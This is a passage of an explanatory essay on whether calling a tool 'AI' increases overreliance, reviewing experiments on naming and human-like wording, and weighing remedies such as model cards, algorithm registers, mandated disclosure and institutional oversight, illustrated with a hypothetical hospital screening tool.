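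If people follow an "Automated Monitoring Aid" this readily, overreliance can occur without the name "artificial intelligence", though the name could still add to it. Suppose nurses follow 60% of wrong flags from a "statistical model" and 65% from an "artificial intelligence". The name then accounts for one in 13 of the wrong flags they follow from the "artificial intelligence". Renaming the tool would lower the rate by five percentage points in this example, whereas Skitka's training lowered the equivalent rate by about 21.

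Skitka's data also give the critics some support. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions. If beliefs about a machine affect reliance, then a name that changes those beliefs could affect it too. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because every student who had the aid knew it by the same name. (That name has since lost ground. Everett and colleagues, citing a 1999 paper by Skitka and two co-authors on simulated flight, describe the aid's directives as "AI recommendations".)

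### Names that sound objective

Replacing "AI" with a drier name might even increase overtrust. "Risk instrument" suggests a measuring device, like a thermometer. Nurses don't check whether a thermometer reading takes last week's operation into account, because the thermometer measures a temperature the patient already has. A risk score is an estimate, and its formula may omit such facts. A nurse who treats the score as a measurement sees as little reason to open the patient's record as one who treats it as an expert's judgement.

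In a related argument about official labels, Everett and colleagues warn that developers could use badges certifying "trustworthy" AI to win trust that their systems don't deserve, much as companies exaggerate how green their products are. The FrameWorks interviews also fit the view that the name "AI" is not the cause, because they included talk of divination even though they were about "predictive algorithms".

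People can expect too much of a tool even when its name is plain. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the task was to rank the 50 American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the "statistical model" to rank 30 states exactly right, but it got six. Participants also rated the model above themselves at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, qualities that people tend to call objective.

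But these participants also expected to get 17 ranks exactly right themselves, and people got about two. In proportion, they overestimated themselves more than the model. They may have been optimistic about an unfamiliar task rather than especially impressed by statistics. Nobody in the experiment saw the same model under the name "AI", so the estimate for that name might have been even higher. The argument counts against swapping one short name for another, but less against Tucker's practice of describing a tool in full, particularly if the description includes the error rate.

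### What each side predicts

An experiment that changes only the name could distinguish between these views if it had three groups of nurses. One group would read "artificial intelligence", another would read "statistical model", and the third would read only that a program computes a score from age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Some flags would be wrong, and in those cases the patient's record would contain evidence against them. The researchers would log which nurses open the record and which follow the flag.

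| View | Wrong flags followed under "AI", compared with "statistical model" | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The name causes overtrust | More | Nurses open fewer records under "AI" |
| "AI" is only a category | The same | Nurses credit the tool with the same abilities under either name |
| "AI" puts people on their guard | Fewer | Nurses may follow fewer correct flags too |
| Workload and design cause overreliance | About the same, and many under both | Changing the workload or the screen has a much larger effect |
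| Technical names reassure | Fewer, or the same | Nurses who read only the description follow fewer than those who read "statistical model" |

Two of these views predict that nurses will follow fewer wrong flags when the tool is called "AI" than when it is called a "statistical model". Including a third group of nurses, who read only a description without a name, helps tell the two views apart. If the word "AI" makes people wary, the "AI" group should follow fewer wrong flags than the third group. If technical names reassure people, the "statistical model" group should follow more than the third group. Without the third group, researchers who found no difference between the two names couldn't tell whether neither name misleads people or both mislead them equally.

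The experiment would also need nearly 1,500 nurses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%, if each nurse judged one wrong flag. Researchers should ask the nurses beforehand what they think of AI, because opposite effects on admirers and sceptics could cancel out.

If people lose confidence in machines they see make mistakes, any extra reliance due to the name should shrink as nurses get feedback on which flags were wrong. An experiment without feedback therefore tests the name where it probably has the most influence. Its participants are more like a judge deciding on bail than a nurse who gets a second test result the next morning.

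## Two other remedies: publish error rates, or regulate design and use

Operators who rarely learn how a case turned out can't discover a tool's error rate themselves, so one remedy is to give it to them in writing. Supporters of this remedy think that if operators know that 9 flags in 100 are correct, it hardly matters whether the developer calls the tool "artificial intelligence". Others doubt that busy people can use such figures, and would rather have governments regulate how organisations test, design and use the tools.

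### Model cards and nutrition labels

The best-known format for publishing such figures is the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. (The lead author is Margaret Mitchell, not the Mitchell who wrote about wishful mnemonics.) A card's nine sections cover who built the model, what it is for, the conditions that may affect its performance (such as people's age or the type of camera), the measures and threshold the developer chose, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and any remaining warnings. Under the proposal, developers should report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as older women, because a good average can hide a high error rate in one group.

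One of the two sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. It gives four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, including the "false discovery rate", the share of flags that are wrong. (Subtracting this from 100% gives the positive predictive value.) This rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, so the program was more likely to be wrong when it classed an older man as smiling. The card also warns against using the program to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only how each face looked. The program keeps its wishful name, a "smiling" classifier, but a buyer who reads the warning knows that it doesn't detect happiness.

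Mitchell and colleagues hoped that the cards would be read by software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's output, among others. Developers, at least, have adopted the format. *What's documented in AI?* analysed about 32,000 cards, and the 2024 study lists card-writing tools from the US Census Bureau and from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A nurse who sees "high risk" on a screen is less likely to come across the card, because it is published with the model and not shown on that screen.

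"Nutrition labels" started as one of several proposals for describing datasets, and the term now also covers short summaries of algorithms. Food labels are useful partly because their fixed layout lets a shopper compare two cereals line by line. Model cards don't allow this, because developers may tailor the sections and choose their own measures. If one developer reports sensitivity and another overall accuracy, a hospital can't tell from the two cards which tool is better. Some laws specify what developers must disclose, particularly about medical software, but most classifiers have no equivalent of the food label. According to NL Digital Government, Amsterdam's "Ethische bijsluiter", named after the leaflet in a packet of pills, helps professionals use algorithms responsibly.

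### Public registers

A model card describes a model, whereas a public register records which organisations use a tool on people. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a count of 34 registers in the European Union and reports that neither of the two most developed European standards for register entries has a field for attaching a model card.

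Britain's register uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that the government launched in November 2021 and made mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The register held fewer than ten records in 2022 (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*), 59 when the government published *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*, OECD website). By the end of 2025, departments had published records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025.

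Each record has two tiers. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), describes Tier 1 as a few sentences for the general public on what the tool does and why. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaign groups and other public bodies. It names any supplier and the official accountable for the tool, and covers how staff use the output, what training they get, how people can appeal, what data the developer used and what could go wrong.

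The performance field has looser requirements. The guidance suggests several measures, including "precision", another name for positive predictive value, but each organisation chooses its own. A hospital could therefore report that the screening tool is 91% accurate and omit that 91% of its flags are wrong. In the guidance's worked example, a fictional tool that assigns children to schools, the performance field mentions checks that the software runs properly, a comparison between groups, and counts of overrides and successful appeals, but no error rate. However, a tool that applies admission rules needs one less than a classifier does. Pi and colleagues found that no outside body verifies the records, and a department that publishes nothing faces no penalty and can keep using its tool.

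Dutch evidence suggests that few readers are satisfied with such registers. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people from Dutch public organisations, oversight authorities and campaign groups. The oversight authorities and campaign groups did not find the registers useful. According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen's research also showed that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

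The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well the British register's records increase public understanding of, and trust in, government algorithms. Increasing trust is an awkward aim, because honest information about a poor tool should lower trust in it. If readers trusted the screening tool's flags more after reading a record about it, the record would probably have made overtrust worse.

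Whether a tool counts as "AI" can also determine whether a register lists it. Peljto and colleagues point out that European Commission guidelines from 2025 give logistic regression as an example of something that isn't an AI system. A register that follows this definition could omit the hospital's screening tool if it is a logistic regression, however many people it flags. The British standard would cover the tool because it includes statistical models in its definition of "algorithmic tool".

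### A label for the screening tool

A useful label would show the operator the figures that organisations can leave out of cards and registers. The label below is for the screening tool. Its results by age are invented, but they add up to the totals for all 10,000 people.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing which adult patients should have a second test for the condition |
| What the score means | An estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the patient has the condition now, based on age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The hospital flags scores above 0.10 |
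| Of every 100 flags | 9 are correct and 91 are false alarms |
| Of every 100 patients with the condition | The tool flags 90 and misses 10 |
| Patients under 65 | 5 in 100 flags are correct. The tool flags 80 in 100 patients with the condition and 6 in 100 without it |
| Patients aged 65 and over | 14 in 100 flags are correct. The tool flags 94 in 100 patients with the condition and 21 in 100 without it |
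| Tested on | 10,000 adults at general hospitals (8,000 of them under 65), of whom 1% had the condition |
| Tested by | A university hospital with no financial tie to the developer |
| Do not use | To diagnose the condition or rule it out; for children; where far more or far fewer than 1% of patients have the condition; after recent surgery, which can alter laboratory results |

A reader can combine rows of this label to check whether the scores are calibrated. All flagged patients scored above 0.10, so if the scores were calibrated, more than 10 in 100 flags would be correct. Only 9 in 100 are, so scores above the threshold are slightly too high on average.

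The results by age show why one figure per group isn't enough. A flag is almost three times as likely to be correct for an older patient as for a younger one, but an older patient without the condition is more than three times as likely to get a false alarm. A developer could quote whichever of these figures sounded better. Mitchell and colleagues recommend publishing all the error rates for this reason. In their example, people who run a surveillance system may worry most about missing somebody, while the people under surveillance worry about false alarms.

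They also recommend confidence intervals. Only 30 of the younger patients in this test had the condition, and the tool flagged 24 of them. With so few cases, the true sensitivity for younger patients could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%, which is much less certain than the label's "80 in 100" suggests.

The row on who did the testing matters because most of the other rows depend on it. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards strictly enough to prevent misleading claims.

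### How an accurate label can mislead

Suppose every figure on the label is correct, and the hospital decides to use the tool in routine health checks for its own staff. These people are healthier than the patients in the test, and only 0.1% of them have the condition. If the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, then of every 100,000 people:

correct flags = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false flags = 99,900 × 0.09 = 8,991

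positive predictive value = 90 ÷ (90 + 8,991) ≈ 1%

Only about 1 in every 100 flags is now correct. A nurse who has read the label expects 9 in 100 to be correct, about nine times the true number, and so overtrusts the tool because of the label. The warning in the last row might prevent this, but only if somebody notices it and knows how common the condition is among the staff.

The developer could print the positive predictive value for several base rates:

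| Share of people who have the condition | Correct flags per 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 53 |

This works if the hospital knows which line applies. To find out, it would have to give the second test to a random sample of staff, including people the tool didn't flag. A sample of 1,000 would contain one case on average and could easily contain none or three, so the hospital would need a much larger sample. The tool's sensitivity may also change, because staff who have the condition but feel well enough to work are probably at an earlier stage, which the tool may detect less often.

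A label can also go out of date when the developer updates the model or the hospital changes the threshold. Under the British guidance, organisations should revise a record after a substantive change, but Pi and colleagues note that each organisation decides for itself what counts as substantive.

### Who has to use the information

Experiments are needed to test whether operators make better decisions when they see such figures. Some critics think the effort spent on disclosure should go elsewhere. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), two American law professors, made the general argument in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They examined laws that require a better-informed party to give standard information, such as those requiring lenders to state the cost of a loan, doctors to explain the risks of surgery, and police to tell suspects their rights. They found several hundred such laws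 in three American states, and concluded from existing studies that disclosure usually fails to improve people's decisions.

Their explanation is that disclosure requires too many things to go right. Legislators must choose the facts that matter. The company must collect them and present them clearly, though it may have reasons not to. Then the recipient must read the disclosure, understand it and apply it to an unfamiliar decision. A short, clear form doesn't solve this, because people receive so many forms. A nurse who works with a dozen scoring tools would have a dozen labels to remember. Labels also tend to grow. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of food labels, to which lawmakers keep adding items. Adding confidence intervals and a table of base rates would make the screening tool's label longer too.

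They also argue that disclosure can do harm. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may think they have dealt with the problem. Disclosure most benefits people with the education and time to use the information, who needed the least help to begin with. And a court may refuse to strike out an unfair contract term because the company disclosed it. Similarly, a developer that had printed "9 in 100 flags are correct" could blame the nurse for not reading it.

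How far this applies to classifiers depends on the reader. Most of their examples involve decisions that people face once or twice in their lives, and they accept that people become expert at decisions they make regularly. A hospital's purchasing department routinely compares products and can hire a statistician. A patient just told of a "high risk" score is much more like the borrowers and surgical patients in their studies. Judges are somewhere in between, because they make many decisions but get little feedback on them.

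Ben-Shahar and Schneider's works differ on how completely disclosure fails. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". The 2010 article is more moderate and accepts that very simple disclosures can succeed. Its main example is the hygiene grades that Los Angeles County puts in restaurant windows. Customers seem to have responded to the grades, and restaurants became cleaner.

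A letter grade would be harder to design for classifiers than for restaurants. A kitchen is equally clean whoever eats there, but the share of the screening tool's flags that are correct falls from 9% among one hospital's patients to 1% among its staff. An inspector would have to grade the tool separately for each setting where it was used.

### The person who is supposed to check

Many governments rely on people to catch algorithms' errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that provide for human oversight. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green objects that most research shows people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow wrong advice, override good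 advice and give extra weight to whatever the algorithm measures, often without realising it.

Training helps only partly, as Skitka's experiments with simulated flights also found. Green thinks the task itself is the problem. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

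That argument is less convincing for a tool like the hospital's. The nurse doesn't need to predict better than the tool, because a second test will settle the matter, and the patient's record may include facts that the formula leaves out. Green replies that people don't reliably combine such facts with an algorithm's advice, but he also cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

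His second objection is that requiring human oversight makes it easier to adopt bad tools. He discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court required each score to come with a written list of concerns about the program. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. There's no point in showing judges scores that may never change a sentence, and scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, in which case their accuracy matters. In his view, the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all.

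In this case, the court relied on both remedies that the critics distrust, a warning to judges and the judges' discretion, and neither required anyone to improve COMPAS.

Oversight also lets companies and officials blame the people overseeing a system. After police in Detroit arrested an innocent man because of a wrong face match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Publishing the error rate would have added little, because the chief could have stopped the programme and already knew the rate. Green thinks the chief and the companies should have been held responsible for the arrest.

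### Testing, design, approval and bans

Ben-Shahar and Schneider don't propose a single replacement for disclosure. In their 2015 essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, they ask policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would help. Their 2010 article suggests expert advice, sensible defaults and, in some cases, prohibition. At the hospital, a default might give every flagged patient the second test unless a doctor records a reason against it, so the nurse wouldn't have to interpret the score.

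Green has a more detailed plan for government agencies, which he calls institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that staff make better decisions with the tool. Researchers would run the experiments first with members of the public in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then with practitioners. If the agency adopted the tool, it would keep recording how staff used it.

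Testing the tool by itself can't replace these experiments. Suppose nurses working alone find 70 of the 100 patients with the condition, the tool alone flags 90, and nurses using the tool find 80. The tool has helped the nurses, but the hospital would find ten more cases if it sent every flagged patient straight to the second test. Neither the developer's sensitivity figure nor a survey of nurses' satisfaction would show this. In 2021 Green found no policy that required an agency to test people and an algorithm together before using the algorithm.

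A government could also put the duty on developers and forbid them to sell a tool that has not passed. China's registration system for algorithms shows that this is possible on a large scale. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms by November 2025. Companies submit a security assessment, using a template for their type of algorithm, and can't launch a service without registering. However, the system covers services offered to the public and focuses largely on content and social stability, so it isn't a model for checking a hospital's error rates. Pi and colleagues also doubt whether officials can verify everything that companies submit. Some local governments also have an interest in approval. Shenzhen, for example, pays companies up to a million yuan for each algorithm they register.

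Design can reduce the need for vigilance. A system can require operators to record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, so that they can't simply adopt it. Green cites two experiments in which such "cognitive forcing" helped. The drawback is the extra work. A hospital buys a screening tool so that nurses can look closely at 981 people instead of 10,000, and they save no time if they must judge every patient first. As a compromise, the hospital could mix the 981 flagged patients with 981 others chosen at random, and have nurses assess all 1,962 without knowing which ones the tool had flagged.

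Some decisions may not suit an algorithm at all. Green sorts decisions by how much individual judgement they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He calls an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests and outsiders can examine it, whether or not its users trust it.

| | Decision needs little individual judgement | Decision needs much individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, and use the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps | People decide without it |
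| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm largely decides | People decide, and use the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps |

Sending somebody for a cheap and harmless test takes little individual judgement, so if the screening tool passed its trials, Green's scheme would favour less human checking. A nurse who discards the tool's flags may only be discarding correct ones. Sentencing takes a great deal of judgement, so the scheme would rule out using a program with known flaws.

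The agency's written case would then go to the public or an elected body for approval. Green's example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on what they plan to do, and the council discusses it at an open meeting. This moves responsibility from the officer who reads the output to the officials who chose the tool. It also requires councillors to understand error rates, though they can consult experts and have more time to decide than the officer does.

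Finally, a government can ban a use. Green supports banning police use of face recognition, as several American jurisdictions had already done, and argues that greater accuracy wouldn't remove the objection to mass surveillance. A ban also protects people who would never read a label, but it prevents good uses too. Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the same point about risky mortgages, which ruin some borrowers but let others buy a home they couldn't otherwise afford. The case for banning a classifier is stronger when errors are hard to reverse, as with an arrest, than when the classifier's output only leads to another blood test.

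### The reply from defenders of disclosure

Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. He accepts many of their criticisms but thinks they ignore successes such as energy labels on appliances and fuel economy figures for cars. He also says they confuse disclosures that governments require with the long terms and conditions that companies' lawyers write to protect the companies. An iTunes contract that informs nobody is poor evidence against a short table of error rates.

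Orts adds that disclosure can work even if no outsider reads it, because a company must measure something before reporting it. Research on algorithms offers some support for this. Nieuwenhuizen found signs that filling in registers disciplines agencies, and called the registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Officials had to ask whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks.

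The second sample card from Mitchell and colleagues covers a program that scores online comments for "toxicity". Some users discovered that the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did much better. Mitchell and colleagues think developers might find such faults sooner if they had to publish results by group with every release.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that expert readers, such as consumer groups, need mandatory disclosure, since these groups can get information themselves and often test products. They can test a blender this way, but nobody can calculate the positive predictive value of a hospital's screening tool without knowing which flagged patients turned out to have the condition, and only the hospital and perhaps the developer hold those records. Under Green's proposal, agencies would need the same figures to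 justify a tool, and he wants them to publish the result. A law requiring hospitals to give this data to an independent tester could therefore be useful even if no nurse read a label.

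## Does the name change trust? The experiments

Psychologists who study reactions to automated decisions have described the system to participants as an "algorithm", a "computer program", "artificial intelligence" or something else, usually without giving a reason. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, suspected that these varying terms explained some of the contradictions between studies. They tested this in two online experiments, which several later studies build on.

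### Competent, and slightly human

In the first experiment, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms for a system and learned nothing else about it. They then rated their agreement with statements about the system on a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements were about competence (it "can be used flexibly for various tasks") and others about human likeness (it "has intentions"). The second experiment, with 622 people, measured trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average scores for the six terms used in both experiments.

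| Term | Competence | Human likeness | Trust to evaluate staff | Trust to assign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.71 | 1.82 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 1.90 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
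| Human manager | – | – | 4.61 | 5.38 |

"Artificial intelligence" scored significantly higher for competence than five of the other nine terms. It scored 0.57 points higher than "sophisticated statistical model", a difference of more than one standard deviation, which is large for a change of wording. It also scored highest for human likeness, but its score of 2.39 was below the middle of the scale, so people on average still disagreed that AI had intentions or a mind of its own.

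These results support the critics' claim that the name "AI" suggests general competence, but "computer program" scored slightly higher and "computer" higher still, at 4.23. Calling a hospital's screening tool a computer program instead would probably not lower anyone's expectations. "Decision support system", which hardly anyone would call hype, scored 2.33 for human likeness, almost the same as "artificial intelligence".

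The same participants then rated the system on thirteen tasks, including diagnosing illness, identifying faces, assessing job applications and predicting whether offenders would reoffend, on a five-point scale from "worse than a human" to "better than a human". Here the term made no significant difference. The average scores for "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model" differed by less than 0.01 points, and a true difference of more than about 0.3 is unlikely given the margin of error. The task mattered far more, with people rating the system about 1.7 points higher at identifying faces than at diagnosing mental illness, whatever the term.

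Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human led people to lump all the terms together as "not a human". Another possibility is that people stop thinking about the name once they have a specific task to consider. Someone who hears only "artificial intelligence" may think of everything AI might do, while someone asked whether it can read an X-ray would think about X-rays. The analysis also averaged the effect over all thirteen tasks, so it would have missed a term that raised ratings for some tasks and lowered them for others.

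### One name, two tasks

The second experiment found that the effect of a term can depend on the task. It reused two stories from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee. In one, the system tells factory workers which machine parts to check, based on how often each part has broken down. In the other, it evaluates call centre staff by analysing the content and tone of their calls. Each participant read one story containing one term and said how much they trusted the system to do the job well.

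Of the six machine terms, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least and "sophisticated statistical model" most for evaluating staff. They also trusted "algorithm" significantly more than "artificial intelligence" for this task. For assigning work, "sophisticated statistical model" ranked last and "artificial intelligence" ranked third.

This reversal is lopsided, though. The statistical model's lead of 1.19 points in evaluating staff is much too large to be chance, whereas AI's lead of 0.34 points in assigning work could well be. The safest reading is that the name "AI" reduced trust in one task and made little difference in the other. (Langer and colleagues write that "algorithm" and "sophisticated statistical model" led to higher trust "overall", but the regression figures behind this describe only the evaluation of staff.)

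Their tentative explanation is that people aren't surprised when a machine schedules maintenance, so they take little notice of what it is called. A machine judging employees is more controversial, so people look for clues in the name. If that is right, the name should matter most where the use of classifiers is most disputed, as in hiring or sentencing, and may make people warier in those cases.

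People thought "artificial intelligence" more capable than a "sophisticated statistical model" but trusted it less to evaluate staff. They may have been uncomfortable with a powerful machine judging somebody. The story was about an employee called Chris, which probably encouraged them to see the system from the point of view of the person being judged. A manager with 500 recordings to get through might care more about capability. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the statistical model was called "sophisticated" and the AI wasn't, and neither experiment tested "statistical model" without the adjective.

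### Shoppers and the word "AI"

Marketing researchers have found a more consistent effect. In experimental surveys of more than 1,000 American adults, Mesut Cicek and colleagues compared product descriptions that mentioned AI with descriptions that didn't (Washington State University, *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*). Products were less popular when the description mentioned AI. According to Cicek, the term lowers "emotional trust", which lowers intention to buy. Fortune (2024) reported that emotional trust and intention to buy were both lower for products that participants considered risky, such as cars.

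This fits the view that the label works as a warning. But emotional trust is closer to comfort with a product than to an estimate of its accuracy, and a person can feel uneasy about a tool they believe is rarely wrong. Shoppers can also refuse to buy, whereas a nurse whose hospital has already bought a screening tool has to decide what to do about a flag, and disliking AI may not affect that decision much.

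### Does the noun change reliance?

The experiment most relevant to the critics' case is by Leffrang and Mueller, who labelled a standard statistical model "AI". *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports that the label changed how people perceived the model but not how far they followed its advice. We would expect this result if the name affects the early steps of the supposed mechanism but the effect fades before it changes behaviour.

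A different pair of terms, "algorithm" and "chatbot", did change behaviour. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) compared them on two tasks, predicting stock prices and measuring romantic attraction. In the first study, 115 people said whose advice they would prefer. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a term and a task, and measured reliance by the weight of advice. On both tasks, people preferred the "algorithm" and followed its advice more.

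So the name alone can affect how much people rely on advice. But this result counts against the argument that classifiers benefit from the reputation of chatbots, because people followed advice less when its source was called a chatbot. Perhaps they reasonably doubted that a program built for conversation would be good at predicting stock prices. The result fits better with the opposite worry, that a dry technical name makes people less careful, though it doesn't by itself show overreliance.

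### Human-like wording

Critics object to human-like descriptions as well as to the name. Inie and colleagues tested such descriptions with eight pairs of invented products, such as two legal tools or two drones. They wrote two short sales pitches for each product, one with human-like wording and one without. For each pair, the 954 participants read a human-like pitch for one product and a plain pitch for the other, then said which product they would trust more, which would give its users better output, or both.

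When asked about their own trust, people chose the product with the human-like pitch 2,544 times out of 4,985 (51%). With so many choices, the true figure is unlikely to be much above 52%.

Results for some products differed from the average. In the first round of the survey, 74% of people chose a recommender for hobbies over a financial one when the hobby tool had the human-like pitch, and 58% did when it had the plain one. One of the drones was chosen less often with the human-like pitch (39%) than with the plain one (52%). Both gaps were smaller in the second round, which used a different type of human-like wording for each product. The figures were then 66% and 58% for the hobby tool, and 48% and 49% for the drone. With eight pairs and several ways to divide the results, a few such differences would appear by chance.

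Many participants commented that they trusted neither product and had picked the less bad option. The 51% therefore doesn't measure how much they trusted either one, and human-like wording could have raised or lowered trust in both products without changing that figure.

The comments also showed that some people didn't realise the plain wording described AI. The plain pitch for a personal assistant said "automatic pattern matching" where the human-like version said "artificial intelligence". A participant who read the plain pitch wrote that they would trust the assistant with their data "more than any AI". Another chose a legal tool because they thought it didn't use neural networks, but the pitch had only renamed them "weighted networks". For these two people, removing the term took away a reason for caution. A developer worried about public distrust of AI could exploit this by following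 the critics' advice.

A sales pitch of under 80 words might be too short to have much effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used texts of seven or eight pages. They had 718 Americans each read about either recommendation systems or large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in human-like or plain language. The human-like text on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain text said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as losing control of AI, replacing doctors and teachers, and AI's effect on society.

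The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real effect with how well they fit no effect. Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. The data favoured no difference between human-like and plain wording for twelve of the thirteen measures and were inconclusive for the other.

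Another 97 people read articles about the severe dangers of AI. Afterwards, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. A single reading session could therefore change some opinions, but human-like wording had no such effect.

Three of the thirteen measures concern the complaint that human-like language hides who is responsible. Participants read about a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility. Those who had read the human-like text did not place more of the blame on the AI. This is some evidence against the complaint, but the question listed the developer or deployer as a possible answer, whereas a sentence such as "the AI flagged her" mentions neither.

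Dorsch and Deroy, in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested the effect of calling AI "trustworthy", a human-like adjective, instead of "reliable". They gave 478 people guidelines that used one word or the other, then asked them about three situations in which AI assisted a driver. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, how confident they would feel using it, or how readily they accepted the technology overall.

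Two of the eight questions about acceptance did show a difference. People who had read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that it would be easy to learn to use and that it "cares about our well-being". Because there were eight questions, the result for ease of use could easily be chance. The result for caring is stronger, but the "trustworthy" text had said that such AI should care about ethical norms, so participants may only have been repeating what they had read. If official badges for "trustworthy" AI mislead people, as Everett and colleagues fear, the adjective alone is probably not the reason.

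### Claims of sophistication

Telling people that a system is advanced seems to have more effect than using human-like words. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students at an American university a practice job interview. The students later rated six of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and anxiety. They then read about an "AI model" that had supposedly scored the interview. Half read that a graduate student had built it from 150 transcripts and that its complexity was "Basic". The others read that Meta had built it using 63 million news articles and that its complexity was "Advanced". Both groups saw scores that actually came from trained human coders, and rated twelve answers, including the original six.

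Students who thought the model was advanced gave ratings closer to its scores. They were also more likely to have revised their earlier ratings towards those scores, and more willing to apply its advice in future interviews. But they did not report significantly more trust in it on a twelve-item questionnaire.

A survey of trust would have missed this change in behaviour, as it would have in Skitka's flight simulator. But the students who read the "advanced" description did report slightly more trust. With only 21 people in each group, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, so the developer's name and the dataset's size may have raised trust too.

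The students did not necessarily make a mistake. A model built with more data and expertise is often better, so giving its scores more weight would have been sensible if the description had been true. The problem was the false description, so the experiment supports rules against false claims more than rules against the term "AI", which both groups read.

Expecting AI to help doesn't always affect results. Von Felten and colleagues asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary office mouse under three conditions. In one, the students knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, they believed AI was correcting jerky movements, and in the third, they believed AI was adjusting the cursor using signals from a sensor on their other hand. The researchers staged a small connection error and a fake display to make the story convincing. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI,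 but they were no faster or more accurate, and afterwards they didn't rate the mouse as easier to use or the work as lighter.

Most of these experiments can't show whether trust was too high, because nobody knows how well an invented product would work. In this study, the AI's help had no real benefit, so any trust in it was overtrust. However, the students had heard specific false claims about what the software did, and believing those claims had nothing to do with the name. With 28 people, the study could also have missed a small effect on performance.

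Von Felten and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Kosch and colleagues had a different result. Participants who believed an AI was adapting to them rated their performance higher after the task as well as before it, though they did no better. Perhaps people can feel how well they are clicking on targets, and so correct their expectations, but can't do this as easily with other tasks. A nurse who never learns which flags were wrong would have even less evidence for correcting their expectations. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* similarly suggests that chatbot names such as "pro" and "mini" shape what users expect before they start.

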